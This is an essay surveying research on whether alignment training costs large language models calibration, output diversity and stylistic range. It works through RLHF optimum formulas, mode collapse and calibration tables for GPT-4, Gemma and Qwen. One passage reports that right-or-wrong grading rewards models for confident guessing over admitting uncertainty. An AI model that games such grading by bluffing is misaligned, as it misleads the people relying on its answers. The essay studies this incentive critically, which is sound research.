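# Alignment costs that persist in the largest language models: calibration, output diversity and writing style

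## The claim that larger models pay no alignment tax, and how to test it

A large language model is first trained to predict text. To turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests, its developer trains it again on examples and judgments that people supply. This second round of training can make the model worse at some things it could do before, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Experiments at the AI company Anthropic in 2021 and 2022 suggested that this loss occurs only in small models. Models with fewer than about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) became less accurate on standard tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion did as well as before or better.

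Other losses fit that account less well. Aligned models tend to be overconfident in their answers. They also give fewer different answers when sampled repeatedly on one open question, and they write in a narrower range of styles. The early experiments hardly measured any of this, so separate tests are needed to find out whether these losses also shrink as models get larger.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

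A base model is trained only to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. After training on enough web pages, books and code, it can continue almost any document plausibly, but that does not make it helpful. When OpenAI researchers gave GPT-3, a base model, a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story assignments.

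Everything that happens to the model afterwards is post-training. The classic procedure comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who turned GPT-3 into an assistant named InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 on those answers with the same next-token loss as before. This step is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to score answers so that the scores reproduce the rankings. The difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

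P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. Training against a reward model of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which documents a software toolkit for such training, also gives this sequence as the typical recipe.

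Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a later, simpler method that needs neither the reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Developers combine these methods freely. The aligned model is the version they release as an assistant, often labeled "instruct" or "chat".

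### The early results on size

Early evidence on this claim did not involve RLHF. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested seven Anthropic models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with a long prompt placed before each query. The prompt contained fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The paper also tested context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. On two Python programming tests, the prompt hurt the small models' performance but improved that of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, both methods slightly reduced accuracy at every size, with no clear trend. The paper also warns that a small alignment tax from prompting is not evidence that stronger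 interventions will have none.

InstructGPT was a stronger intervention. Its scores fell below GPT-3's on several public tests, and Ouyang and colleagues partly remedied this by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage. They concluded that RLHF is a low-tax technique. But they also published the scores of every version at three sizes, so we can calculate the tax at each size by subtracting InstructGPT's scores from GPT-3's. The table below shows the results for "zero-shot" tests, which have no worked examples in the prompt.

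| Points lost against GPT-3 | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2), RLHF | 6.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 |
| The same, with pretraining text mixed in | 6.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning over paragraphs (DROP), RLHF | 3.0 | 7.6 | 14.5 |
| The same, with pretraining text mixed in | 3.0 | 9.3 | 12.3 |
| French–English translation, RLHF | 10.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 |
| The same, with pretraining text mixed in | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

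Under plain RLHF, the largest model lost the most on all three tests. At 175 billion parameters, mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 but very little of the loss on DROP. I would not conclude much from three sizes, though, especially since all three models were trained with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, which was much smaller than the largest of them. With worked examples in the prompt, the version trained with pretraining text came within two points of GPT-3 on both reading tests at every size, so part of the zero-shot loss may have come from answer format.

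The best-remembered result came from Anthropic a month later. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF across the same range of sizes and averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, commonsense and text completion. Small models lost accuracy, which the researchers describe as a severe alignment tax. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models beat their base versions zero-shot and matched them when the prompt contained worked examples. The pattern was the same for programming. The researchers answer the question of whether alignment training compromises capability in large models with "an almost-categorical no". Their tentative explanation is that larger models are much less prone to forgetting old skills while learning new ones.

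Bai and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the result for small models. Almost all of their preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference model scoring a small model's output had been trained on little text like it. Training was also less stable for the smaller models. Some of the tax on small models may therefore come from the experimental set-up.

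The claim has nonetheless lasted. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), an October preprint by an independent author, tabulates how a range of alignment problems change with model size, as reported in earlier papers. In the row for the alignment tax, the "worse with scale" column is empty. The other columns list the Anthropic results, the flat Lambada tax and a study of forgetting, so the entries concern accuracy and lost skills. A separate row lists calibration as improving with size, but that trend doesn't show how much calibration alignment removes. Output diversity and style have no row, although *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that post-training and larger scale both make stories more alike. Even for accuracy, the InstructGPT scores above suggest that the "worse with scale" column should not be empty. Canale makes no claim about current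 frontier models.

### What accuracy cannot register

Nearly all of these tests have one right answer per question, and they score the model's top choice. Suppose a base model gives four options probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and post-training sharpens this distribution by raising each number to the fifth power and rescaling, which gives 0.79, 0.19, 0.02 and less than 0.01. Both models pick the first option, so their accuracy is identical on any set of such questions, and an accuracy test would show no alignment tax. But if that option is right 40% of the time, the base model's confidence is exactly correct and the sharpened model's is 39 percentage points too high. Ten random draws would also yield an average of 3.5 different options from the base model and 2.1 from the sharpened one.

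Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, generated their benchmark answers at temperature 0, where the model always emits its most probable token. Their results therefore could not show any changes among the less probable tokens.

Early papers did hint that alignment narrows a model's outputs. Bai and colleagues remark that models after reinforcement learning typically have "much narrower, lower-entropy output distributions". Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as plain ones to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. Worried that narrowing would distort the programming results, they let their largest models make up to 100 attempts per problem and counted a success if any attempt passed. A model that repeats itself should do worse on this test, but the RLHF model still outperformed the plain one at every number of attempts when each used its best sampling settings. This is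 decent evidence that narrowing did not stop the model from finding a working program, but it is little evidence about tasks where many different answers are acceptable.

InstructGPT's scores include one that comes closer to measuring spread. In two tests of social bias, the model divides its probability between two sentences, and the entropy of that split ranges from 0 bits (all on one sentence) to 1 (an even split). After SFT, entropy fell more in larger models, by 0.17, 0.19 and 0.23 bits from smallest to largest on one test and by 0.09, 0.10 and 0.17 on the other. Yet the final InstructGPT models, trained with pretraining text mixed in, were within 0.01 bits of GPT-3 under the same neutral prompt. Choosing between two given sentences is very different from writing freely, but the reversal suggests that the training recipe matters at least as much as model size.

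### Defining the tax and the measures

For a model with N parameters, the tax is a difference:

tax(N) = score of the base model(N) − score of the aligned model(N)

A positive value is a loss and a negative value is a bonus. Where a lower score is better, the base model's score is subtracted from the aligned model's. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) does this at each model size, subtracting the base model's gap from the aligned model's.

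The tax shrinks with scale if tax(N) falls as N rises, but dividing it by the base score can give a different trend. With pretraining text mixed into training, InstructGPT's translation loss was flat in absolute terms as model size increased, at 4.9, 4.6 and 4.6 points. As a share of GPT-3's own score, it fell from 16% to 12% because the larger base models translated better. The relative figure is useful where small models have little to lose, but it is nearly useless for calibration error because the base value can be close to zero. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports base errors of 0.02 to 0.07 on one benchmark, and dividing by numbers that small can make noise look like a trend.

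**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured within groups of answers given at similar confidence and weighted by group size. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap is 0.20. If it gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right, the gap for that group is 0, and the ECE over all 200 is 0.10. The confidence may be the probability the model assigns internally or a figure it writes out, and the two may differ.

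ECE can fall as models get larger even if their confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If two aligned models are 100% confident in every answer, a small one that is right 30% of the time has an ECE of 0.70, and a large one that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.40. A shrinking calibration tax therefore has to be interpreted alongside accuracy and average confidence.

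To compute semantic entropy, a tester samples the model several times on one prompt, sorts the answers into classes by meaning, and calculates −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each class. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0 bits, an even split between two meanings gives 1 bit, and ten different meanings give about 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten samples. Long texts are harder to sort. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses a second language model to label each story on eight attributes, including genre, setting and the main character's name, and averages the entropy over the eight. The result depends on how fine the classes are, so scores can only be compared within one set-up.

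**Distinct answers in k samples.** This is the number of different answer classes among the k samples. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports an average, over 200 questions with ten samples each, of 9.26 distinct answers from the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and 3.58 from the aligned version. The count is easy to understand but ignores proportions. Nine identical answers and one different answer count as two, the same as an even split between two answers, although the entropies are 0.47 bits and 1 bit.

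### The limits of comparing a model with its own base

The natural test is to compare a base model with its aligned version at several sizes within one model family. This removes differences between families in data and design, but it does not isolate the effect of size.

Post-training often differs between the sizes of a model family in data, settings and sometimes method. Even InstructGPT's preliminary fine-tuning used batches of 32 examples for the two smaller models and 8 for the largest. Size and recipe are harder still to separate when the models come from different families, as in *The Alignment Tax*. Its aligned 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 7.27 distinct answers, its 7-billion-parameter Mistral model 7.87 and its 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 3.58. These results don't establish that the loss of diversity grows with size, because three companies trained the models in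 three ways and the experiment compared all of them with Qwen's base model instead of their own. The paper attributes the variation to both scale and recipe, but its data cannot show how much each contributed. The Qwen3 loss cannot be traced to one stage of the official training either, because Alibaba has not published the models as they stood after SFT alone.

Developers often train small models partly on the outputs of larger ones, which is called distillation. A small aligned model may then inherit its narrow range of outputs from a large aligned model, which would make any trend with model size look weaker. If the base model's training data already contains assistant-style text, the base model is partly aligned, and the difference between it and the aligned model understates the alignment tax.

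Canale defines the capability cost of alignment at a fixed level of safety. This makes for a cleaner comparison, because a large model might need less training than a small one to reach good behaviour. Official releases are not matched for safety, and their base and aligned versions also differ in competence. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) compared a diverse 3-billion-parameter base model with its much more uniform aligned version and acknowledged that the pair cannot separate the effect of alignment from that of the competence it brings. The base model's answers were also far worse. Because some of a base model's variety is variety among bad answers, a measured loss of diversity means little without a check on quality.

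Above all, few comparisons cover the largest models, where the question is most interesting. Most of the trends Canale collected rest on two to five model sizes, and many stop at 70 billion parameters. Few developers have released a base model above 100 billion. Extrapolating from smaller models is risky because, if a cost is the sum of parts that grow at different rates, the fastest-growing part eventually dominates. Canale proves that a fit on small models then underestimates the growth at large ones. The largest closed models have no public base version, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report is a rare case of a developer publishing calibration before and after post-training. Without base scores, outsiders can measure how confident or repetitive a deployed assistant is and compare it with people or other assistants, but they cannot calculate how much post-training changed it.

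## Why preference training can narrow a model of any size

Even without a base model for comparison, the mathematics of training offers some guidance, because it shows which behaviour each training objective favours and whether that depends on the number of parameters.

### Next-token training and calibrated confidence

In pretraining, a model that gave the true next token probability q incurs a loss of −ln q. Suppose that on some group of two-option questions, the model's favourite answer is right 70% of the time and the model gives it probability q. Its average loss is then

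−0.7 · ln q − 0.3 · ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61. It rises to 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99, and grows without limit as q approaches 1. Statisticians call a loss a proper scoring rule if reporting the true probability minimises it.

On its own, this guarantees calibration only for a model that minimises the loss perfectly, and no real model does. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025), shows that a much weaker condition is enough. The model only has to be "locally loss-optimal", meaning that reweighting its answers based only on its confidence would not lower its loss. To measure confidence, the researchers sample the model many times on one question, sort the answers by meaning, and take the share with the most common meaning. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on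 only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every answer with the most common meaning by 9/14, then rescaling all the probabilities to total 1, lowers its confidence to 60%. This reduces the loss by about 0.02 per question without teaching the model any new facts, so the original model was not locally loss-optimal.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if it is locally loss-optimal in this sense. This is because, when the adjustment multiplies the top class's probability by e^τ, the slope of the loss at τ = 0 equals confidence minus accuracy. If the two differ, a small change in τ in one direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, no value of τ lowers it, because the loss is convex in τ. They also prove that a model close to satisfying one property is close to satisfying the other.

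The rest of their explanation is conjecture with partial support. They assume that pretraining makes all the easy improvements. The closest proof, by Błasiok and colleagues (2024), covers an idealised case. It shows that if small models can represent a set of adjustments, then once the loss is minimised over slightly larger models, those adjustments cannot reduce it further. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that a small extra circuit can represent the correction, provided that the model can compute, at every point in writing an answer, how likely the answer is to end up in its top class. They do not prove that training would find that circuit. Their predictions use a simpler condition, that a base model should be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, before writing its first token, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings. The mechanism should fail on questions unlike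 the model's training data, and when the model reasons at length before answering, because it cannot predict its conclusion in advance.

Size matters little here. A model needs enough capacity to represent the correction, but the theory gives no reason for calibration to keep improving with size beyond that point, and Nakkiran and colleagues found no such improvement in the base models they tested. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simpler version of the argument, in which they check calibration at a single probability threshold. They note that a model that gives every possible text the same probability would pass this check.

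### Rewards for being right

Now replace the loss with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the same questions, a model that gives its favourite answer with probability q earns on average

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is a straight line that rises with q, so the best value of q is 1. The calibrated model scores 0.58, and the model that always gives its top answer scores 0.70. But the second model's confidence is 1.00 while its accuracy is 0.70, a calibration gap of 0.30.

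For a fully sharpened model, the gap equals the error rate, so it shrinks as larger models answer more questions correctly. The gap would be no smaller on questions that are equally hard for the larger model.

Nakkiran and colleagues expect SFT to preserve calibration because it uses the same proper loss as pretraining. They see no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one. However, their theory does not rule out calibration after these methods.

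Kalai and colleagues describe a related incentive to guess instead of saying "I don't know". When answers are graded only as right or wrong, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as an error. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way and give no credit for abstaining. A penalty of t/(1 − t) points for errors would change the incentive, because answering would then raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. For t = 0.9, the penalty would be 9 points.

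This argument concerns what benchmarks favour and doesn't measure how strongly developers train towards them. The incentive more directly affects whether a model admits uncertainty in its text, since a model could answer every question and still have calibrated internal probabilities.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. The bound holds for any learning algorithm and any number of parameters, so even a very large model will face questions on which it has to guess or abstain. A model that answers from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never errs, but the same theory implies that it must be miscalibrated by their measure. Some departure from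 the base model's calibration may therefore be worthwhile.

### The distribution that preference training aims at

RLHF scores answers on general quality as well as correctness. Let r(y) be the reward model's score for answer y, π(y) the probability that the model in training gives it, and π_ref(y) its probability under a frozen reference model. Training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

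The second term penalizes the trained model for drifting from the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's own answers. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π in a few lines. Add a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

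r(y) − β · [ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Rearranging gives ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant, and therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the total equal 1. The optimum is the reference model with each answer reweighted by its reward. DPO starts from the same formula, as Lambert notes in his course on RLHF.

The consequences are easiest to see in the ratio of two answers:

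π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) draw two conclusions from it in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. First, if two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β, so a rare but correct solution stays rare relative to a common one. Second, if the rewards differ, a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. At β = 0.001, a value they use as an example, the optimum is effectively a single answer.

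The same arithmetic applies to writing style. Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers use bulleted lists, and lists add half a point to the reward. Under the preference formula for reward models, raters would choose the answer with the list 62% of the time, which is a mild preference. But at β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a list by e^5, or about 148, so lists appear in 97% of answers.

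The penalty protects calibration if β is large enough. For example, a reference model might give the two options in the earlier question probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which are also their expected rewards. With β = 1, the optimum gives the favourite a probability of 0.78, a calibration gap of 0.08. With β = 0.1, the probability rises to 0.99 and the gap to 0.29.

### A preference for familiar text

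If rewards measured quality alone, equally good answers would keep their original proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters also favour familiar text. Psychologists have found that people like things they have met before and tend to believe text that is easy to read. The paper measures how typical an answer is by its log-probability under the base model, and adds this to the reward with a weight α:

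r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π_ref(y)

Putting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among answers of equal true quality, the last factor cancels, so each answer's probability is proportional to its base probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the power is 5. Three equally good stories with base probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 end up at 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. The same effect across many prompts would produce mode collapse, the concentration of a model's answers on a few of the many acceptable ones.

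A better reward model would not help, because it would reproduce the raters' bias more accurately. More data of the same kind would not help either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that such biases persist as the preference dataset grows.

To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when typicality was measured with Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and 0.65 with the base version of GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's predicted chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation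 below the mean to one above it.

These numbers fit the formula less well than they seem to, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the regression used the average per token. If the reward contains α times the per-token average, the exponent for an answer of T tokens is 1 + α/(βT). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the published formula gives an exponent of 6.7. The corrected version gives 1.57 for a ten-token answer and 1.06 for a hundred-token one, which is hardly any sharpening. The regression is decent evidence that raters lean towards typical text, but it doesn't show that this bias is strong enough to collapse the diversity of long answers. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity or tone, so part of the estimate may reflect real quality.

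The paper also tested five base models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, and the larger models tended to do so somewhat more often. The pairs were not matched for correctness, so this trend could mean that α rises with size or just that larger models assign more probability to better answers.

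### Disagreement over the cause of collapse

Many researchers attribute this narrowing to the direction of the KL penalty. Standard RLHF uses reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's answers and so penalises the model little for dropping answers that the reference model would have given. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and penalises such omissions heavily. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) repeats the usual view that reverse KL makes a model settle on one mode. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports experiments in which training with reverse KL produced a single style of solution and forward KL produced several.

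GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this account. In their analysis, the reward, the reference model and β together determine the target, which usually concentrates on one region under either kind of KL when regularisation is weak or rewards are equal. They also show that adding a forward KL penalty to a reward is not the same as minimising forward KL towards a reward-weighted target, so the penalty need not make the model cover every mode. In their experiments, neither penalty was enough by itself. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also finds theoretical reasons why both can fail in RLVR. Reverse KL leads to the exponential reweighting described above, and large rewards can overwhelm forward KL. The paper illustrates the problem with a 24-parameter network. The positive results for forward KL may still hold at particular reward sizes and penalty strengths, but they don't show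 that it works in general.

A model trained with a KL penalty can still suffer mode collapse in practice if β is small. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that the penalty prevents collapse, but its proof is correct only in the narrow sense that every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability at the optimum, because an exponential is never zero. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.001, the optimum divides the weaker answer's odds by e^1000, so no one would ever see that answer in a sample.

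Some developers leave out the penalty. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a public RLVR run on OLMo-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model, with β set to 0. The formula for π* then no longer applies, but training still pushes probability towards high-reward answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, from the 2026 ICML conference, attributes the collapse to maximising average reward itself. In a simplified version of training, every step adds η · r(y) to the log-probability of each answer and then rescales, so after t steps the model is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(ηt · r(y)). This is the earlier formula with 1/(ηt) in place of β, so longer training has the same effect as a weaker penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly finds that in planning tasks diversity keeps declining without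 a KL term, while adding one lets a capable base model keep some of its diversity but lowers its training accuracy.

Training can also narrow a model more than the theoretical optimum would. In theory, equally rewarded answers keep their relative probabilities, but *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work in which RLVR amplified the base model's imbalance among correct answers, even with a KL penalty. One possible explanation is that training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. With eight attempts per question, a correct solution with probability 0.40 appears at least once 98% of the time, while one with probability 0.01 appears only 8% of the time. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) also contrasts the theoretical optimum with the collapse that researchers observe in practice.

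### Where model size can enter

The formula for the optimum has no term for the number of parameters, with or without typicality bias. Model size can therefore affect the optimum only through the base distribution, the reward and β.

How much a model narrows depends on its base distribution. The table below gives the entropy, in bits, of four distributions over three equally good answers, before and after raising them to the fifth power.

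| Base probabilities | After sharpening | Bits before | Bits after | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.32 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.00 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.68, 0.16, 0.16 | 1.57 | 1.23 | 0.34 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.99, 0.004, 0.004 | 1.37 | 0.08 | 1.29 |
| 0.95, 0.025, 0.025 | above 0.99, near 0, near 0 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

Preference training removes the most diversity when the base model's distribution is moderately uneven, because a nearly even distribution loses almost none and a very uneven one has little to lose. The theory alone does not predict whether this loss grows or shrinks with model size. It could shrink if larger base models spread their probability more evenly over good stories, or grow if they come to mildly favour one story.

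Rewards may also change with size, for instance if a developer pairs a larger model with a larger reward model or collects new comparisons on the larger model's outputs. The developer also chooses β. According to the RLHF Book, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller to adjust β by up to 2% per step to stay near it. Using the same target at every size would keep the total drift roughly constant, even if β varied.

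Large deployed models may narrow less than the formulas predict, because the formulas describe an optimum, while real runs stop early, use limited samples and often mix in other objectives, as InstructGPT did with pretraining text. The reference model may also be an SFT model rather than the base model, in which case the formula leaves out any changes SFT already made. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that SFT can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data. A larger model might fit its post-training data more tightly and finish closer to the optimum, in which case the narrowing would grow with size even if the optimum stayed the same.

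## Calibration before and after alignment, from one billion parameters to GPT-4

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated and that reward-based training will raise their confidence above their accuracy, and published measurements match both predictions. The effect of model size is harder to interpret. The usual measure of calibration error tends to fall as aligned models get larger, but mostly because they answer more questions correctly. Larger models remain about as confident in their wrong answers as smaller ones.

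### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compares GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each question, the researchers took the probability the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D. They grouped these probabilities by size and checked how often the options in each group were right. The report describes the base model as highly calibrated and states that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

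Accuracy hardly changed, averaging 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the post-trained model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. Some individual scores changed much more, rising on 13 exams and falling on 15, with AP Chemistry up 13 points and AP Microeconomics down 13. On the exams, unlike in the calibration test, the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. Still, one could not have detected the change in calibration from the exam average.

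The size of an error like GPT-4's is easy to misjudge, because scoring all four options limits how large the ECE of a confident model can be. Take a model with accuracy a that gives its chosen letter a probability of 1 and the other three 0. A quarter of its probabilities are then 1s, which are too high by 1 − a on average. The rest are 0s, which are too low by (1 − a)/3 on average, because the right answer is among those three letters in a fraction 1 − a of the questions. The weighted average is

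¼ · (1 − a) + ¾ · (1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2

OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the whole of MMLU. If the tested part was about as hard, and post-training left accuracy roughly unchanged, a GPT-4 that assigned 100% probability to each answer it chose would have had an ECE of only about 0.07. An equally confident model with 30% accuracy would have had an ECE of 0.35. A low ECE in a very accurate model is therefore weak evidence that the model ever assigns less than 100% probability to its answers.

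A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, had reported that post-training damaged calibration. It also found that base models became better calibrated on multiple-choice questions as they grew. If a base model improves with size and its aligned version does not, the calibration gap between them widens. In practice the gap can widen only slightly this way, because the base models in later studies have calibration errors of only a few hundredths at almost every size.

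GPT-4 is a single model of undisclosed size, so its plot cannot show a trend. For that, researchers have turned to open model families.

### Gemma and Qwen from 1 to 27 billion parameters

Hu and colleagues tested four sizes of Google's Gemma-3 and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in both base and official aligned versions. Their main benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question. They used the standard form of ECE, which uses only the model's confidence in its top answer. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

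| Model | Aligned accuracy | Base ECE | Aligned ECE | ECE at full certainty | Share of that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
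| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

Every aligned model is much worse calibrated than its base model. Alignment changed accuracy by at most three points in either direction, so it raised confidence without a matching gain in knowledge.

Gemma's aligned ECE results suggest that the alignment tax shrinks with model size. It goes from 0.59 at 1 billion parameters to 0.62, 0.51 and 0.44 as the models get larger. Qwen's goes from 0.27 to 0.43 and 0.39, so it does not shrink over the full range.

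But the ceiling on ECE, 1 − a, also falls as accuracy rises. Between the 4- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, ECE fell by 0.16 and the ceiling fell by 0.18, so better accuracy accounts for the whole improvement. As a share of the ceiling, Gemma's ECE rises from 0.77 to about 0.9 and stays there, while Qwen's rises at each step.

The share also has a practical meaning. Let c be the model's average confidence, and split it into the average on right answers, c_r, and on wrong answers, c_w:

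c = a · c_r + (1 − a) · c_w

If a model is overconfident in every group of answers, its ECE is simply c − a. Since c_r cannot exceed 1,

(c − a)/(1 − a) ≤ c_w

The left side is the share of the ceiling, so the share is a minimum for the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, that minimum is 92%. For the smallest Gemma it is 77%, and for the smallest Qwen 46%. (These are minimums, so the true differences between the models could be smaller.)

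Whether a larger model reduces the harm from miscalibration therefore depends on how its answers are used. Someone who accepts every answer will see fewer confident errors with a larger model because it is more accurate. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma gets 52 questions in 100 wrong, while the smallest gets 86 wrong. But a program that sends doubtful answers to a human reviewer needs the model to give its wrong answers low confidence, and the larger models are no better at this.

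If accuracy explains the falling ECE, the fall should disappear on a test where larger models hardly improve. GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions written by experts, is close to such a test. The aligned Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters score 29%, 34% and 36% on it. Their ECE is 0.64, 0.60 and 0.59, and the share of the ceiling is 0.90, 0.90 and 0.93. In Qwen2.5, accuracy rises by less than two points between 3 and 7 billion parameters, while ECE rises from 0.35 to 0.48. Hu and colleagues report that average confidence on GPQA is above 90% for the aligned Gemma models and about 40% for the base models.

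The third multiple-choice benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, contains 23 tasks that require several steps of reasoning. Accuracy does rise with model size on these tasks, and ECE falls accordingly, from 0.48 to 0.33 to 0.30 in the Gemma models. As shares of the ceiling, however, the Gemma values are 0.95, 0.88 and 0.92, and those for the two larger Qwen models are 0.85 and 0.83. These results don't suggest that the loss of calibration disappears with scale, although three or four sizes per family are too few to rule out a slow decline.

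Calibration after alignment can also differ greatly between developers. Meta's aligned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters has an ECE of 0.19 on MMLU-Pro, which is 0.31 of its ceiling, while the Qwen model of about the same size is at 0.79 of its ceiling. This difference is larger than any between sizes within either family. Either Meta's training or the base model it started from preserved much more of the original calibration.

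### Answers in the model's own words

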